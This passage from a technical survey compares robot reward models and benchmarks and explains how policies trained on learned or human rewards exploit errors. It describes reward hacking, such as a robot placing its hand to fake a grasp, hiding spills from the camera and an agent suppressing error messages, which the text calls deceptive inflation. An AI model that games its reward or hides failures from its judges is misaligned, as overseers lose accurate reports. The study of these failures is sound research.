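Lee and colleagues compared 22 models on 2,831 test videos whose grades a person had checked. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 of a grade on average, compared with 0.89 for the same model before this training. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google designed for reasoning about robots, was off by 0.91. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69, but that result is hard to interpret because the model was also used to help write and check the test labels. The commercial models all date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about newer ones. The average error also varied a lot between video sources, from 0.10 on one set to 1.39 on a set with a two-armed robot.

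Lee and colleagues retrained the smaller model without the manufactured failures to see how much they contributed. Its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but on the RoboArena videos the error was about 0.80 with or without them. RoboArena contains real failures, while the failures in the other test videos were manufactured. Lee and colleagues conclude that the manufactured failures broaden the model's coverage. Training on these failures clearly helps the model recognise other manufactured failures, but the test can't establish that it helps with real failures on the other robots.

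In the more demanding test, Lee and colleagues trained a real arm. Each run started from the same policy and used a different source of reward for 6,000 training steps. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
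| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was much more useful than the Gemini model, and came within two trials of the human reward on the drawer task and within five on the monkey task. The Gemini model made some basic errors, such as giving a score of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 to one that opened it. It also gave 5 to an attempt in which the gripper was apparently still holding the monkey above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the closed-drawer video, it reported a firm grasp and a pull that the video did not clearly show.

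### Robometer: learning from failures that nobody scored

A recording cut short is fairly easy to grade, but a real failure may not be. If a robot carries a marker most of the way to a pen holder, drops it and picks it up again, someone would have to score every moment. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, March 2026) avoids this problem by comparing *trajectories*, or recordings of attempts. It is often clear which of two trajectories is better, even if neither has a score.

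Their model, which builds on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, learns to make three predictions at once. Training minimises the sum of their errors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}.$$

The progress term uses successful recordings. The target for frame $t$ of $T$ is $t/T$, so the fourth of eight frames should score 0.5. This assumes steady progress, which is roughly true of a competent demonstration but not of a fumbled one. The target for the success term is 1 for the last frame and 0 for all earlier frames.

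The preference term applies to a pair of videos and one instruction. If the model assigns probability $q$ to the video that is actually better, the error is $-\ln q$. A confident correct answer with $q=0.9$ costs 0.11, and a confident wrong one with $q=0.1$ costs 2.30. The pairs come from three sources:

- **Same instruction, different results.** A successful attempt beats a failed one, and the failed one needs no score.
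- **Different instructions.** A video of the requested task beats a video of another task, which also gets a progress target of zero.
- **Rewound video.** Playing part of a success backwards makes the robot appear to undo its work. The rewound version loses to the original, and its progress targets fall.

Both videos always have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. The training data consist of more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and videos of people.

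Liang and colleagues tested how much each part contributed, using videos from scenes not in the training data. They measured whether the score rises during a successful video, and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the model ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Kendall's τ is 1 if the model ranks every pair correctly and −1 if it gets every pair wrong.

| Training | Rises over a successful video | Ranks attempts correctly (τ) |
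|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, these values of τ mean that the model ranked about 66, 77 and 82 per cent of pairs correctly. The other measure shows none of this improvement. Researchers often use it to evaluate progress rewards, even though a reward that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect score.

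When a policy was trained on a real robot arm, Robometer's reward raised its success rate from 20 to 85 per cent in at most 45 minutes. The smaller RoboReward model raised it to 55 per cent. On a two-stage task, Robometer's reward raised the rate from 20 to 70 per cent, while RoboReward's left it at 20. Each figure comes from 20 trials. Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

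This comparison somewhat favours Robometer, because the reward model had to score each attempt in progress and decide when to end it, whereas Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to grade finished attempts. The results also can't be compared with those of Lee and colleagues, who used a different arm, different tasks and the larger model. Still, the set-up is closer to what a deployed robot needs, since people only had to reset the scene.

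Robometer's reward also helped when the robot had to learn only from stored recordings, some expert and some clumsy. On two tasks with a type of arm absent from Robometer's training data, policies trained with its reward succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative reward.

### TOPReward: reading a probability from an existing model

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, skip the reward training altogether. They show an existing vision-language model the video so far, together with a statement that it shows a robot completing the task. They then read off the probability that the model assigns to "True" as its answer:

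$$r_t=\log p(\text{True}\mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction}).$$

Generative Value Learning (GVL) instead has the model write a completion percentage for the shuffled frames of a video, but this works poorly with smaller open models. With the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the rank correlation between score and time on successful demonstrations was 0.22 for GVL and 0.87 for TOPReward. The trained Robometer model reached 0.84 on the same recordings. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL did better than TOPReward, at 0.57 to 0.43. Chen and colleagues suggest that the chat format Google's interface imposes may be the cause, since adding such a format also worsened results with the open models.

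Liang and colleagues got much weaker results when they tested TOPReward on their own recordings. Its correlation with time was 0.40, compared with 0.94 for Robometer, and its τ for ranking attempts was 0.13. They used a linear rather than a rank correlation, but that doesn't explain the difference from Chen and colleagues' results, which include a linear correlation of 0.86. The recordings differed, and the prompt format may have too. Each team found that its own method performed better, so the claim that an untrained model can match a trained one needs an independent test.

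Chen and colleagues have used TOPReward on a real robot to improve imitation. The policy copies recorded demonstrations but gives more weight to steps that raise the score:

$$w_t=\min\{\exp(\beta\,(r_t-r_{t-1})),\ \delta_{\max}\}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the score affects the weight, and $\delta_{\max}$ caps the weight. With $\beta=1$, the weight below the cap is the new probability of "True" divided by the old one. A step that raises this probability from 1 to 2 per cent therefore gets the same weight as one that raises it from 40 to 80 per cent. Across six tasks, this weighting improved on ordinary imitation. In the best case, it produced ten successes out of ten, compared with seven for ordinary imitation. But the demonstrations were already good, and the policy was never trained by trial and error to raise the score, so it could not learn to exploit the score's errors.

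### What the images carry and what the failures cover

Nobody has to name the hidden quantity in any of these methods, but the reward still depends on evidence about it. For a video $v$ and an instruction $g$, the best possible success classifier outputs

$$F^*(v,g)=\Pr(\text{success}\mid v,g),$$

the share of successes among all attempts at that instruction that produce that video. Two attempts with identical videos must get the same score.

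Suppose the gripper hides the gap that would show whether a peg is seated, and that 70 out of every 100 attempts that look this way end with a seated peg. The best score for these attempts is 0.70, and a yes-or-no verdict will be wrong at least 30 times in 100. More videos from the same camera would only make the estimate of 0.70 more precise. To tell seated pegs from unseated ones, the robot needs a second camera, a force sensor or a tug on the peg. The estimate also applies only to the policy that produced those attempts.

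VICE can't correct for hidden failures by adding negative examples, because those failures look exactly like the user's pictures of success. Treating them as negatives lowers the reward for real successes as well. Asking a person doesn't help either if she sees only the same image.

A different problem arises when the gap is visible but no training attempt stopped a millimetre short. The images contain the necessary information, but training did not require the model to use it, because a rule such as "the gripper reached the socket and then opened" would fit all the data. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a verdict can reject only the failed endings that its negative examples cover. Labelled examples of pegs that stopped short would therefore help, while a second camera would not.

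Failures manufactured from successful recordings fill only part of this gap. Cutting an insertion video early shows a peg that has not gone in yet, changing the instruction means the peg goes into the wrong hole, and rewinding shows a peg coming out. None of these changes can show a peg jammed against the rim, because no peg jammed in the original recording. Examples of jams, slips and crushed parts have to come from real or simulated failures, and someone has to know that the attempt failed.

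Even if a reward is learned from a broad set of failures, a policy trained against it may exploit its remaining errors. In an experiment called CriticHack, training against a fixed learned reward increased both successes and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object. The survey's test set, RRM-Bench-1K, includes cases chosen to expose such errors.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer cannot directly observe contact forces or how secure a grasp is, so it may miss a failure caused by either until the failure becomes visible. A robot carrying a cup in a weak grip can therefore earn rising progress scores until the cup falls.

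## How reward models fail when the decisive fact is out of view

A progress score that keeps rising while a cup slips from the gripper can be wrong for three reasons. The cameras may not show how firmly the fingers hold the cup, in which case no model could work it out from the images. The cup may be visibly slipping, but the model scores the video incorrectly. Or the model may score nearly all of the robot's current attempts correctly, but a policy trained on those scores learns to produce more of the few attempts that the model scores incorrectly.

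As with the peg, another camera is needed when the images lack the evidence, and better training data is needed when the reward model misinterprets evidence that is there. Errors that become more common as the robot trains on the model's rewards are the hardest to catch in advance, because they may be rare before that training starts and barely affect the model's average accuracy.

### A benchmark that labels what each camera shows

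In November 2026, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* introduced RRM-Bench-1K, a test set that distinguishes missing evidence from misread evidence. Its 1,117 videos show learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, with no staged failures. Annotators reviewed each attempt frame by frame and marked every event that changed how much of the task was complete. A program turned these events into a score over time, which falls when the robot loses progress. The annotators rated over a third of the single camera views as giving only partial or, less often, insufficient evidence to judge the task.

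The survey describes four groups of videos, which it calls contrast suites. Each group separates the fact that should earn credit from a cue that usually accompanies it.

| Suite | What it separates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | A motion and its effect | The robot presses a switch that doesn't flip |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | A clean placement and a correct one | The robot puts the object in the wrong place |
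| Persistence/Reversal | An achievement and its survival | The robot knocks over the shelf it was filling |
| Visibility | What happened and what the camera shows | A second view of the same attempt hides the outcome |

The study tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen were specialised reward models, including Robometer, RoboReward and TOPReward. Seven were general vision-language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The last was Jev 1.14, which gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

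When none of the benchmark's cameras can establish an effect, the annotators leave it unresolved and the scoring excludes it. A model would therefore not be penalized for misjudging a peg that looks seated from every angle.

### When the view lacks the fact

The cleanest test of missing evidence compares evaluations of the same attempt from two camera views, one sufficient to judge progress and one reduced. Whenever the task advances or slips back, the evaluator predicts the direction. Its predictions are scored with Macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives advances and setbacks equal weight. The reduced view lowered this score for nearly every evaluator. GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 0.56 to 0.49, Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.62 to 0.56, and Robometer from 0.58 to 0.53.

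When a view showed nothing relevant to the task, most evaluators that compared two frames at a time still reported progress. General models that received the whole video kept their output nearly constant, which seems more sensible, although the benchmark counts it as an error. None of the evaluated interfaces lets a model report that the evidence is insufficient. The closest existing option is the "unanswerable" response of the model ProgressLM, but it flags a video that doesn't match a reference demonstration, which is a different problem.

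Declining to judge an outcome is called *abstention*. Scoring every unseen outcome as zero instead would penalise successes that happen to be hidden. Many algorithms reinforce an attempt according to how far it scores above or below the average, so leaving a hidden attempt out of training has the same effect as scoring it as average. The policy would then be penalised less for a hidden failure than for a visible one. It is safer to respond to an abstention by collecting more evidence, for example by using another camera or tugging on the part.

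Four versions of Robo-Dopamine, and SOLE-R1, accept each camera in a separate input slot, and all scored higher with more views. With three synchronised cameras, a poor main view plus the other two gave better results than a sufficient view alone. A model that received the views tiled into one picture did not improve. The models that improved were still sensitive to which camera filled the main slot. Changing it altered their predictions more often than rerunning the same input did.

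Ambiguous videos are common outside this benchmark too. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) had one person label 200 robot videos from public collections, and 65 were too ambiguous to call a success or a failure. Chen left these out of the accuracy figures, which therefore apply only to videos whose outcome a person could see. Even a confident human label may be wrong if the view misled the annotator.

### When the view shows the fact and the model misreads it

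A reward model that follows the task should lower its score when the robot loses ground. Two numbers measure this. *Precision* is the share of predicted falls that were real, and *recall* is the share of real falls that the model predicted. They combine into

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

GPT-6.1 Sol got the best result, an $F_1$ of 0.37, when given the whole video as input. Its precision was 0.74, but its recall was 0.24, so it missed about three quarters of the falls. When it compared pairs of frames instead, recall rose to 0.36 but precision dropped to 0.33.

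The table compares this measure with two more familiar ones, all from a single camera. The general models received whole videos.

| Evaluator | Correlation with time | Ranking of final results (τ) | $F_1$ for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
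| TOPReward | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The top row is a program that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time. It beats every model because the correlation, which researchers usually compute on successful attempts, compares a score with elapsed time. The program would keep raising its score even after the robot knocked over a shelf of books. On one video of such an accident, five of nine evaluators lowered their scores when the shelf fell, while two ended with higher scores than before the fall.

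A single number can't capture a reward model's quality. RoboReward's five grades, for example, are so coarse that its output stayed the same for about three quarters of changes, yet it was among the best at picking out finished attempts from a large batch. TOPReward's evaluations had conflicted, so it needed an independent test, which these results provide. It ranked final results far less accurately than Robometer and chose the most complete attempt less often than random selection would.

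Reward models miss some falls in task progress because the view is poor, but they also miss falls that are clearly visible. When the robot dropped an object, general models predicted a fall in progress well above their base rate, but they barely exceeded that rate when it put an object in the wrong place. Robometer was among the most responsive to wrong placements, yet it detected at most half of them. A dropped block looks like a setback on any task, but a block in the wrong box looks like progress unless the model compares the box with the instruction.

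### How training multiplies a particular mistake

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) showed what happens when a policy trains on such a misreading. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 per cent of 512 attempts. In another 14.1 per cent it opened the upper drawer further instead. In the rest it did neither, usually because it made little progress. The reward was Robometer's success probability at the end of the attempt.

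By the usual test, Robometer was a good judge of these attempts. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures were of the kind that made little progress, which successes outscored 91 per cent of the time. Against the 72 wrong-drawer failures, successes scored higher only 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

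$$0.17\times0.54+0.83\times0.91\approx0.85.$$

The common failures therefore make it hard to see that the model cannot tell the drawers apart. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one, even though nothing was out of view.

Which outcomes will training increase? Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the initial policy produces attempt $x$, and $r(x)$ its reward. A standard model of training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

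$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Now define

$$\pi_\beta(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $r(x)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$. The best distribution is therefore $\pi_\beta$, called the *exponential tilt* because it multiplies the probability of each attempt by an exponential function of its reward.

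Summing over all attempts with the same kind of outcome $c$ gives that outcome's new share:

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

Weak optimization means a large $\beta$, so $1/\beta$ is close to zero. Taking the logarithm and differentiating at that point leaves

$$\left.\frac{d\ln p_\beta(c)}{d(1/\beta)}\right|_{1/\beta=0}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r].$$

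An outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer opening can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the mean for all attempts. Robometer gave wrong-drawer openings a mean reward of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Both are well above the overall mean, so the rule predicts that wrong-drawer openings will become more common along with successes, despite their slightly lower reward.

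The three means imply that the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. In a rough calculation where every attempt scores exactly the mean for its kind of outcome and $\beta$ is 0.5, the tilt raises successes from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent, and lowers the remaining failures from 69 to 47 per cent. This value of $\beta$ was chosen to give changes of about the observed size, but any large $\beta$ would give changes in the same direction.

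Actual training changed all 252 million parameters of the policy's action generator. Averaged over five runs, training with Robometer's reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the same training used the simulator's true completion signal, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero. With RoboReward's larger model, success rose by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. An engineer who monitored only the success rate would have seen steady improvement under all three rewards.

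The 10.9-point increase excludes attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, because those count as successes. If every attempt that opened the upper drawer further is counted, the increase was 15.7 points under Robometer, compared with 5.0 under the true signal.

Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failure |
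|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so its direction is much better established than its size.

With stronger optimization, the highest-scoring attempts matter more than the averages. In a related study that started from a different policy, 13 of the 16 attempts with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-drawer failures. When Luo and colleagues trained a simpler controller hard enough to concentrate on such high-scoring attempts, its success rate fell.

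### A check before training, and a repair

An engineer can apply the rule before training because it needs only attempts by the initial policy. She runs the policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, she should expect training to produce more of them. In the experiments, this check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

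A harder test of the rule came from a second task, in which the robot stacks a red cube on a block beside a decoy cube. The initial policy chooses a cube by its position, so wrong stacks mostly replace correct ones and should be compared with successes alone. Luo and colleagues made predictions for three arrangements before training. In the one they flagged, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, and training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent. In the other two, training eliminated wrong stacks. Across both tasks, the rule's predictions were correct in all nine studies, although two were made after training.

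The check would still miss any kind of failure that nobody listed in advance. It also requires someone to recognise the listed failures when they happen, and a labeller who can't see whether a peg is seated can't tell the successes from the failures.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix. After each simulated attempt, a program copies the scene, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new images. An attempt that only opened the upper drawer now looks like one that achieved nothing, and its mean reward drops from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average of 0.27. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, nearly the same as training on the true signal. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials.

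The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator, because nobody can reset the objects in a finished video and film it again. A simulator that can move each object also has that object's position, so it can often compute success directly, as it did here. Re-rendering is therefore most useful for tasks whose success is hard to write as a formula. It can't help with a peg that stops a millimetre short, because the instruction names the peg.

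### SOLE-R1: a judge trained on clumsy attempts

Another way to resist exploitation is to train the reward model on the kind of behaviour an unskilled robot produces. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, March 2026) takes this approach with a model built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The model receives the goal, the first frame, recent frames and its own previous score. At each step it briefly describes what has changed, then gives a progress score from −100 to 100.

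For training, Schroeder and colleagues took expert demonstrations in simulation and inserted bursts of random actions, from which the robot only sometimes recovered. They calculated the correct progress score from the simulated distances between gripper, object and goal. They couldn't do this with real videos, so they played parts of them backwards. A second stage of training rewarded the model for accurate scores, since the score is only a small part of the text it writes.

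SOLE-R1 then served as the only reward for robots that started with random movements and had no demonstrations. On 24 of 40 tasks, the robot reached a success rate of at least 50 per cent. It reached that rate on seven tasks when GPT-5 supplied the reward and on five when Gemini did. Success with Robometer and RoboReward was close to zero outside one set of simulated tasks. This is consistent with Robometer's earlier success on a real arm, because the policy there could already do the task some of the time. Only six of the 40 tasks used a real robot, with a single run each.

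The failures also differed in kind. The general models often gave high scores for tasks the robot had not done. When the gripper blocked the view of an object, a model might wrongly score the object as lifted. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand and attributed 42 per cent of GPT-5's failures to false detections of success, compared with 9 per cent of SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1 more often missed a brief event such as first contact (34 per cent), or gave a low score because it couldn't determine whether the robot had grasped or inserted an object (29 per cent).

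Low scores under uncertainty are safer, for the same reason that Lin and colleagues preferred missed rewards to false ones. But a robot that gets no reward for near misses may never learn the task. A low score also isn't an abstention, since the policy receives the same score whether the robot made no progress or the relevant view was missing. The general models in this comparison date from 2025, and newer ones have improved. On RRM-Bench-1K, SOLE-R1's $F_1$ for falls was 0.23, compared with 0.37 for GPT-6.1 Sol. But SOLE-R1 was one of the few evaluators whose results didn't get worse with a reduced view.

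### The case for recording bad behaviour

When Schroeder and colleagues removed the clumsy attempts from the training data and kept only expert videos, some with reversed segments, policies exploited the reward much more often. This supports the argument by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, that laboratories across the field should collect and release recordings of failed, careless and even dangerous robot behaviour.

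The researchers tested whether three reward models ranked pairs of attempts at the same task in the same order as the human ratings in RoboArena. The models matched the human ranking on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, and on 52 to 62 per cent for tasks with tools, where guessing would give 50. In one of the researchers' own recordings, a robot that had to lift a lid without touching a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. In another, two of the models kept raising their scores while nuts spilled off a plate.

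Tian and colleagues attribute this optimism to a shortage of failure data. Language models can learn from huge amounts of bad text, whereas each robot failure takes time to produce and may break something. Researchers who train robots by imitation then filter out the failures that do occur, and artificial failures made from videos of successes don't fully replace real ones. Tian and colleagues also report that including videos of real failures in a model's prompt brought its judgments closer to people's.

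The diagnosis is plausible, but the test ranked attempts by the sum of the rewards at every step, which can favour a long attempt over a short one. A more serious objection is that bad behaviour comes in many kinds. VLAC-Cut, which learned from real failures and recoveries, had the best $F_1$ for falls among the specialised single-camera models, yet it scored half the failures in the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites as highly as typical successes. Robometer also learned from real failures and still confused the two drawers. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend training on examples of the right action applied to the wrong object. Such examples could correct a misreading, but when the view lacks the decisive fact, they could at most teach a model to abstain, and only if someone has labelled what each view shows.

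### Which uses today's models can bear

Today's best models are good at sorting finished attempts. On RRM-Bench-1K, the attempt to which GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score was the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases, compared with less than half for a random choice. The tenth of attempts that Robometer scored highest contained about twice the usual share of full successes. An engineer can reasonably use such models to choose recordings for training, as long as silent failures don't dominate the recordings chosen.

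A reward model that is accurate on one robot may be less accurate on another. RoboJev, an open model that estimates the probability of success, averaged 95.2 per cent accuracy over successes and failures on the type of arm it had trained on, but 78.2 per cent on recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots. The average gap between its estimated probabilities and the actual share of successes grew from 3 to 15 percentage points. Chen warns against taking those probabilities at face value, which also rules out using them as expected rewards on a new robot without recalibration.

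Monitoring requires the model to detect setbacks as they happen. A model that misses three quarters of them can't be the only safeguard on a robot working near people or fragile objects, although it may still be useful as one alarm among several.

According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, no evaluated model is yet good enough for monitoring or for full optimization, the most demanding use. Short training runs on real robots have still produced large gains with Robometer as the reward. For such a run, an engineer needs to measure the outcome separately and count each known kind of failure, including failures within successful attempts.

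## When the human judge sees only part of what happened

A recording that leaves out part of what happened can mislead a human judge, just as it can mislead a reward model. A policy trained on the person's judgments may then learn to produce scenes that the person misjudges.

### A hand between the object and the camera

In the best-known case, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had non-experts compare pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains the procedure. The robot starts with random movements. A person picks the better of two clips, a program looks for the reward function that best explains her choices, and reinforcement learning trains the robot on that reward. The program then shows her the pairs it is least certain about. About 900 choices, which took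 less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Another robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

Researchers still collect judgments from video. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators watch two attempts side by side and, on each of several criteria, choose the better one or mark the two as equivalent. One criterion is how wrinkled a folded pair of shorts is, but neither video shows wrinkles on the underside.

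### From what happened to what the judge rewards

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this situation in four steps:

1. An attempt is a sequence of states $\vec s=s_0,\dots,s_T$ with true return $G(\vec s)=\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t)$.
2. The judge receives only observations $\vec o=\vec O(\vec s)$, such as a video. Different attempts can produce the same video.
3. She forms a belief $B(\vec s\,'\mid\vec o)$ about which attempt lies behind the video. The belief may be wrong.
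4. She assigns the video the average true return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s\,'}B(\vec s\,'\mid\vec O(\vec s))\,G(\vec s\,').$$

When the judge compares two videos whose assigned returns differ by $d$, she prefers the one with the higher assigned return with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta d})$, where $\beta$ measures how consistent her choices are. With $\beta=1$ and a difference of 1.4 points, she chooses it 80 per cent of the time. Enough comparisons therefore reveal the differences in assigned return, but a program that assumes she saw everything treats them as differences in true return. Training then maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the policy's average assigned return, instead of $J$, its average true return.

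The judge's score is the expected reward under her belief about what happened. Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}=J$ if she knows the policy and the environment exactly and updates by Bayes' rule. They call these conditions unrealistic, and training makes them harder to meet because it keeps changing the policy.

### A spill behind a tray

In an invented example, a robot carries soup to a table while a judge watches through one fixed camera. A delivery earns 10 points and a spill loses 8. The robot spills the soup half the time if it moves fast and never if it moves slowly, but moving slowly loses 3 points for the extra time. After a spill, the robot can hide the puddle from the camera by putting its tray in front of it. Trays are often left there for other reasons, so the judge thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that one hides a spill. She therefore gives a delivery with a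 hidden spill $10-0.2\times8=8.4$ points, although it is worth only 2.

| Policy | Average true return | Average assigned return |
|---|---|---|
| Carry slowly | 7 | 7 |
| Carry fast, leave spills in view | 6 | 6 |
| Carry fast, always put the tray there | 6 | 8.4 |
| Carry fast, put the tray there only after a spill | 6 | 9.2 |

Training on her judgments favours the last policy, hiding spills, although carrying slowly is better. Hiding spills stops being favoured only if she suspects a spill behind more than 75 per cent of such trays, and under this policy there is a spill behind all of them. A robot that can't detect spills can still gain by always putting the tray there.

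Training can also reward the robot for hiding a mess it didn't cause. Lang and colleagues give an example in which training rewards a policy for hiding bad luck. Here, the bad luck could be a puddle that someone else left.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For a single attempt, the *overestimation error* is the amount by which the assigned return exceeds the true return, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when the judge errs in the other direction. Let $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ be their averages over a policy's attempts. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, normally the truly best one:

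- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher assigned return than the reference.
- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower true return than the reference.

Hiding spills is deceptive inflation because, compared with carrying slowly, it raises both $\bar E^+$, from 0 to 3.2, and the assigned return, from 7 to 9.2.

In an example of overjustification, the robot carries the soup slowly without spilling any, but the tray, in its usual place, blocks the judge's view of the table. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of a spill, she assigns $7-0.5\times8=3$ points. If the robot lifts the tray to show her a clean table, losing 2 points for the extra time, she assigns 5. Her score rises from 3 to 5, although the true return falls from 7 to 5.

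At least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy with the highest assigned return is not truly optimal and the truly best policy does not also earn the highest assigned return. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation, and it starts from

$$\bar E^+-\bar E^-=J_{\text{obs}}-J.$$

The policy that training selects has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so its right-hand side is larger, which means that either $\bar E^+$ has risen or $\bar E^-$ has fallen. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) makes the same point in terms of evaluation error, $J_{\text{obs}}-J$: a worse policy can look optimal only if its error is high enough to make up for its lower return. Hiding spills reduces the true return by 1 point but increases the error by 3.2 points.

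Lang and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated software agent that could suppress error messages. The penalty was 5 points for a failed installation and a further $r$ for hiding the failure. When installation was worth attempting, the theory predicted that the agent would hide failures as long as the judge's estimate of the probability that a silent log hid a failure stayed below $5/(5+r)$, or 83 per cent for $r=1$. The trained agents stopped hiding failures exactly at the predicted threshold. In another setting, installation succeeded only 10 per cent of the time and the judge was 90 per cent sure that a silent log hid a failure. The best policy was not to try, but the agent attempted the installation and left any error messages visible, because doing nothing looked to the judge like hiding a failure.

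### Why neither failure requires an intention to deceive

In the first definition, "deceptive" describes a policy that systematically causes false beliefs, however the policy arose. The simulated hand could have learned its position because people preferred clips that showed it, without representing the judge. Deliberate deceit would require the robot to aim to change the judge's belief. If someone moved the camera, a robot acting only from habit would keep putting the tray in the old place, while a deliberate deceiver would look for the new blind spot.

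*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, also doesn't require deception to be intentional. Its auditor checks whether an agent's report materially misleads the user, and a failure reported faithfully does not count as deception. Overjustification isn't deception even in this broad sense, because it makes the judge's belief more accurate.

### What feedback can recover, and what it can't

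Suppose the learning program no longer assumes that the judge saw everything, and instead knows her belief for every video. Unlimited comparisons then tell it the assigned return of each video, up to a constant. For a video with the tray in the way, let $x$ be the true return if there is a spill behind it and $y$ the return if there isn't. The program knows that

$$0.2x+0.8y=8.4.$$

The true values, $x=2$ and $y=10$, satisfy this equation, but $x=42$ and $y=0$ also satisfy it, and they would make spilling soup behind the tray the best thing the robot could do. More comparisons would only make the estimate of 8.4 more precise. To determine $x$ and $y$, the program needs a way to relate them to other videos. For example, if a clean table is worth the same behind a tray as in the open, then $y$ is 10 and $x$ must be 2.

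In general, let the matrix $\mathbf B$ turn true returns into assigned ones, and let $\mathbf\Gamma$ turn a reward on states into a return on attempts. Lang and colleagues prove that the judge's choices determine the return up to a constant and an element of

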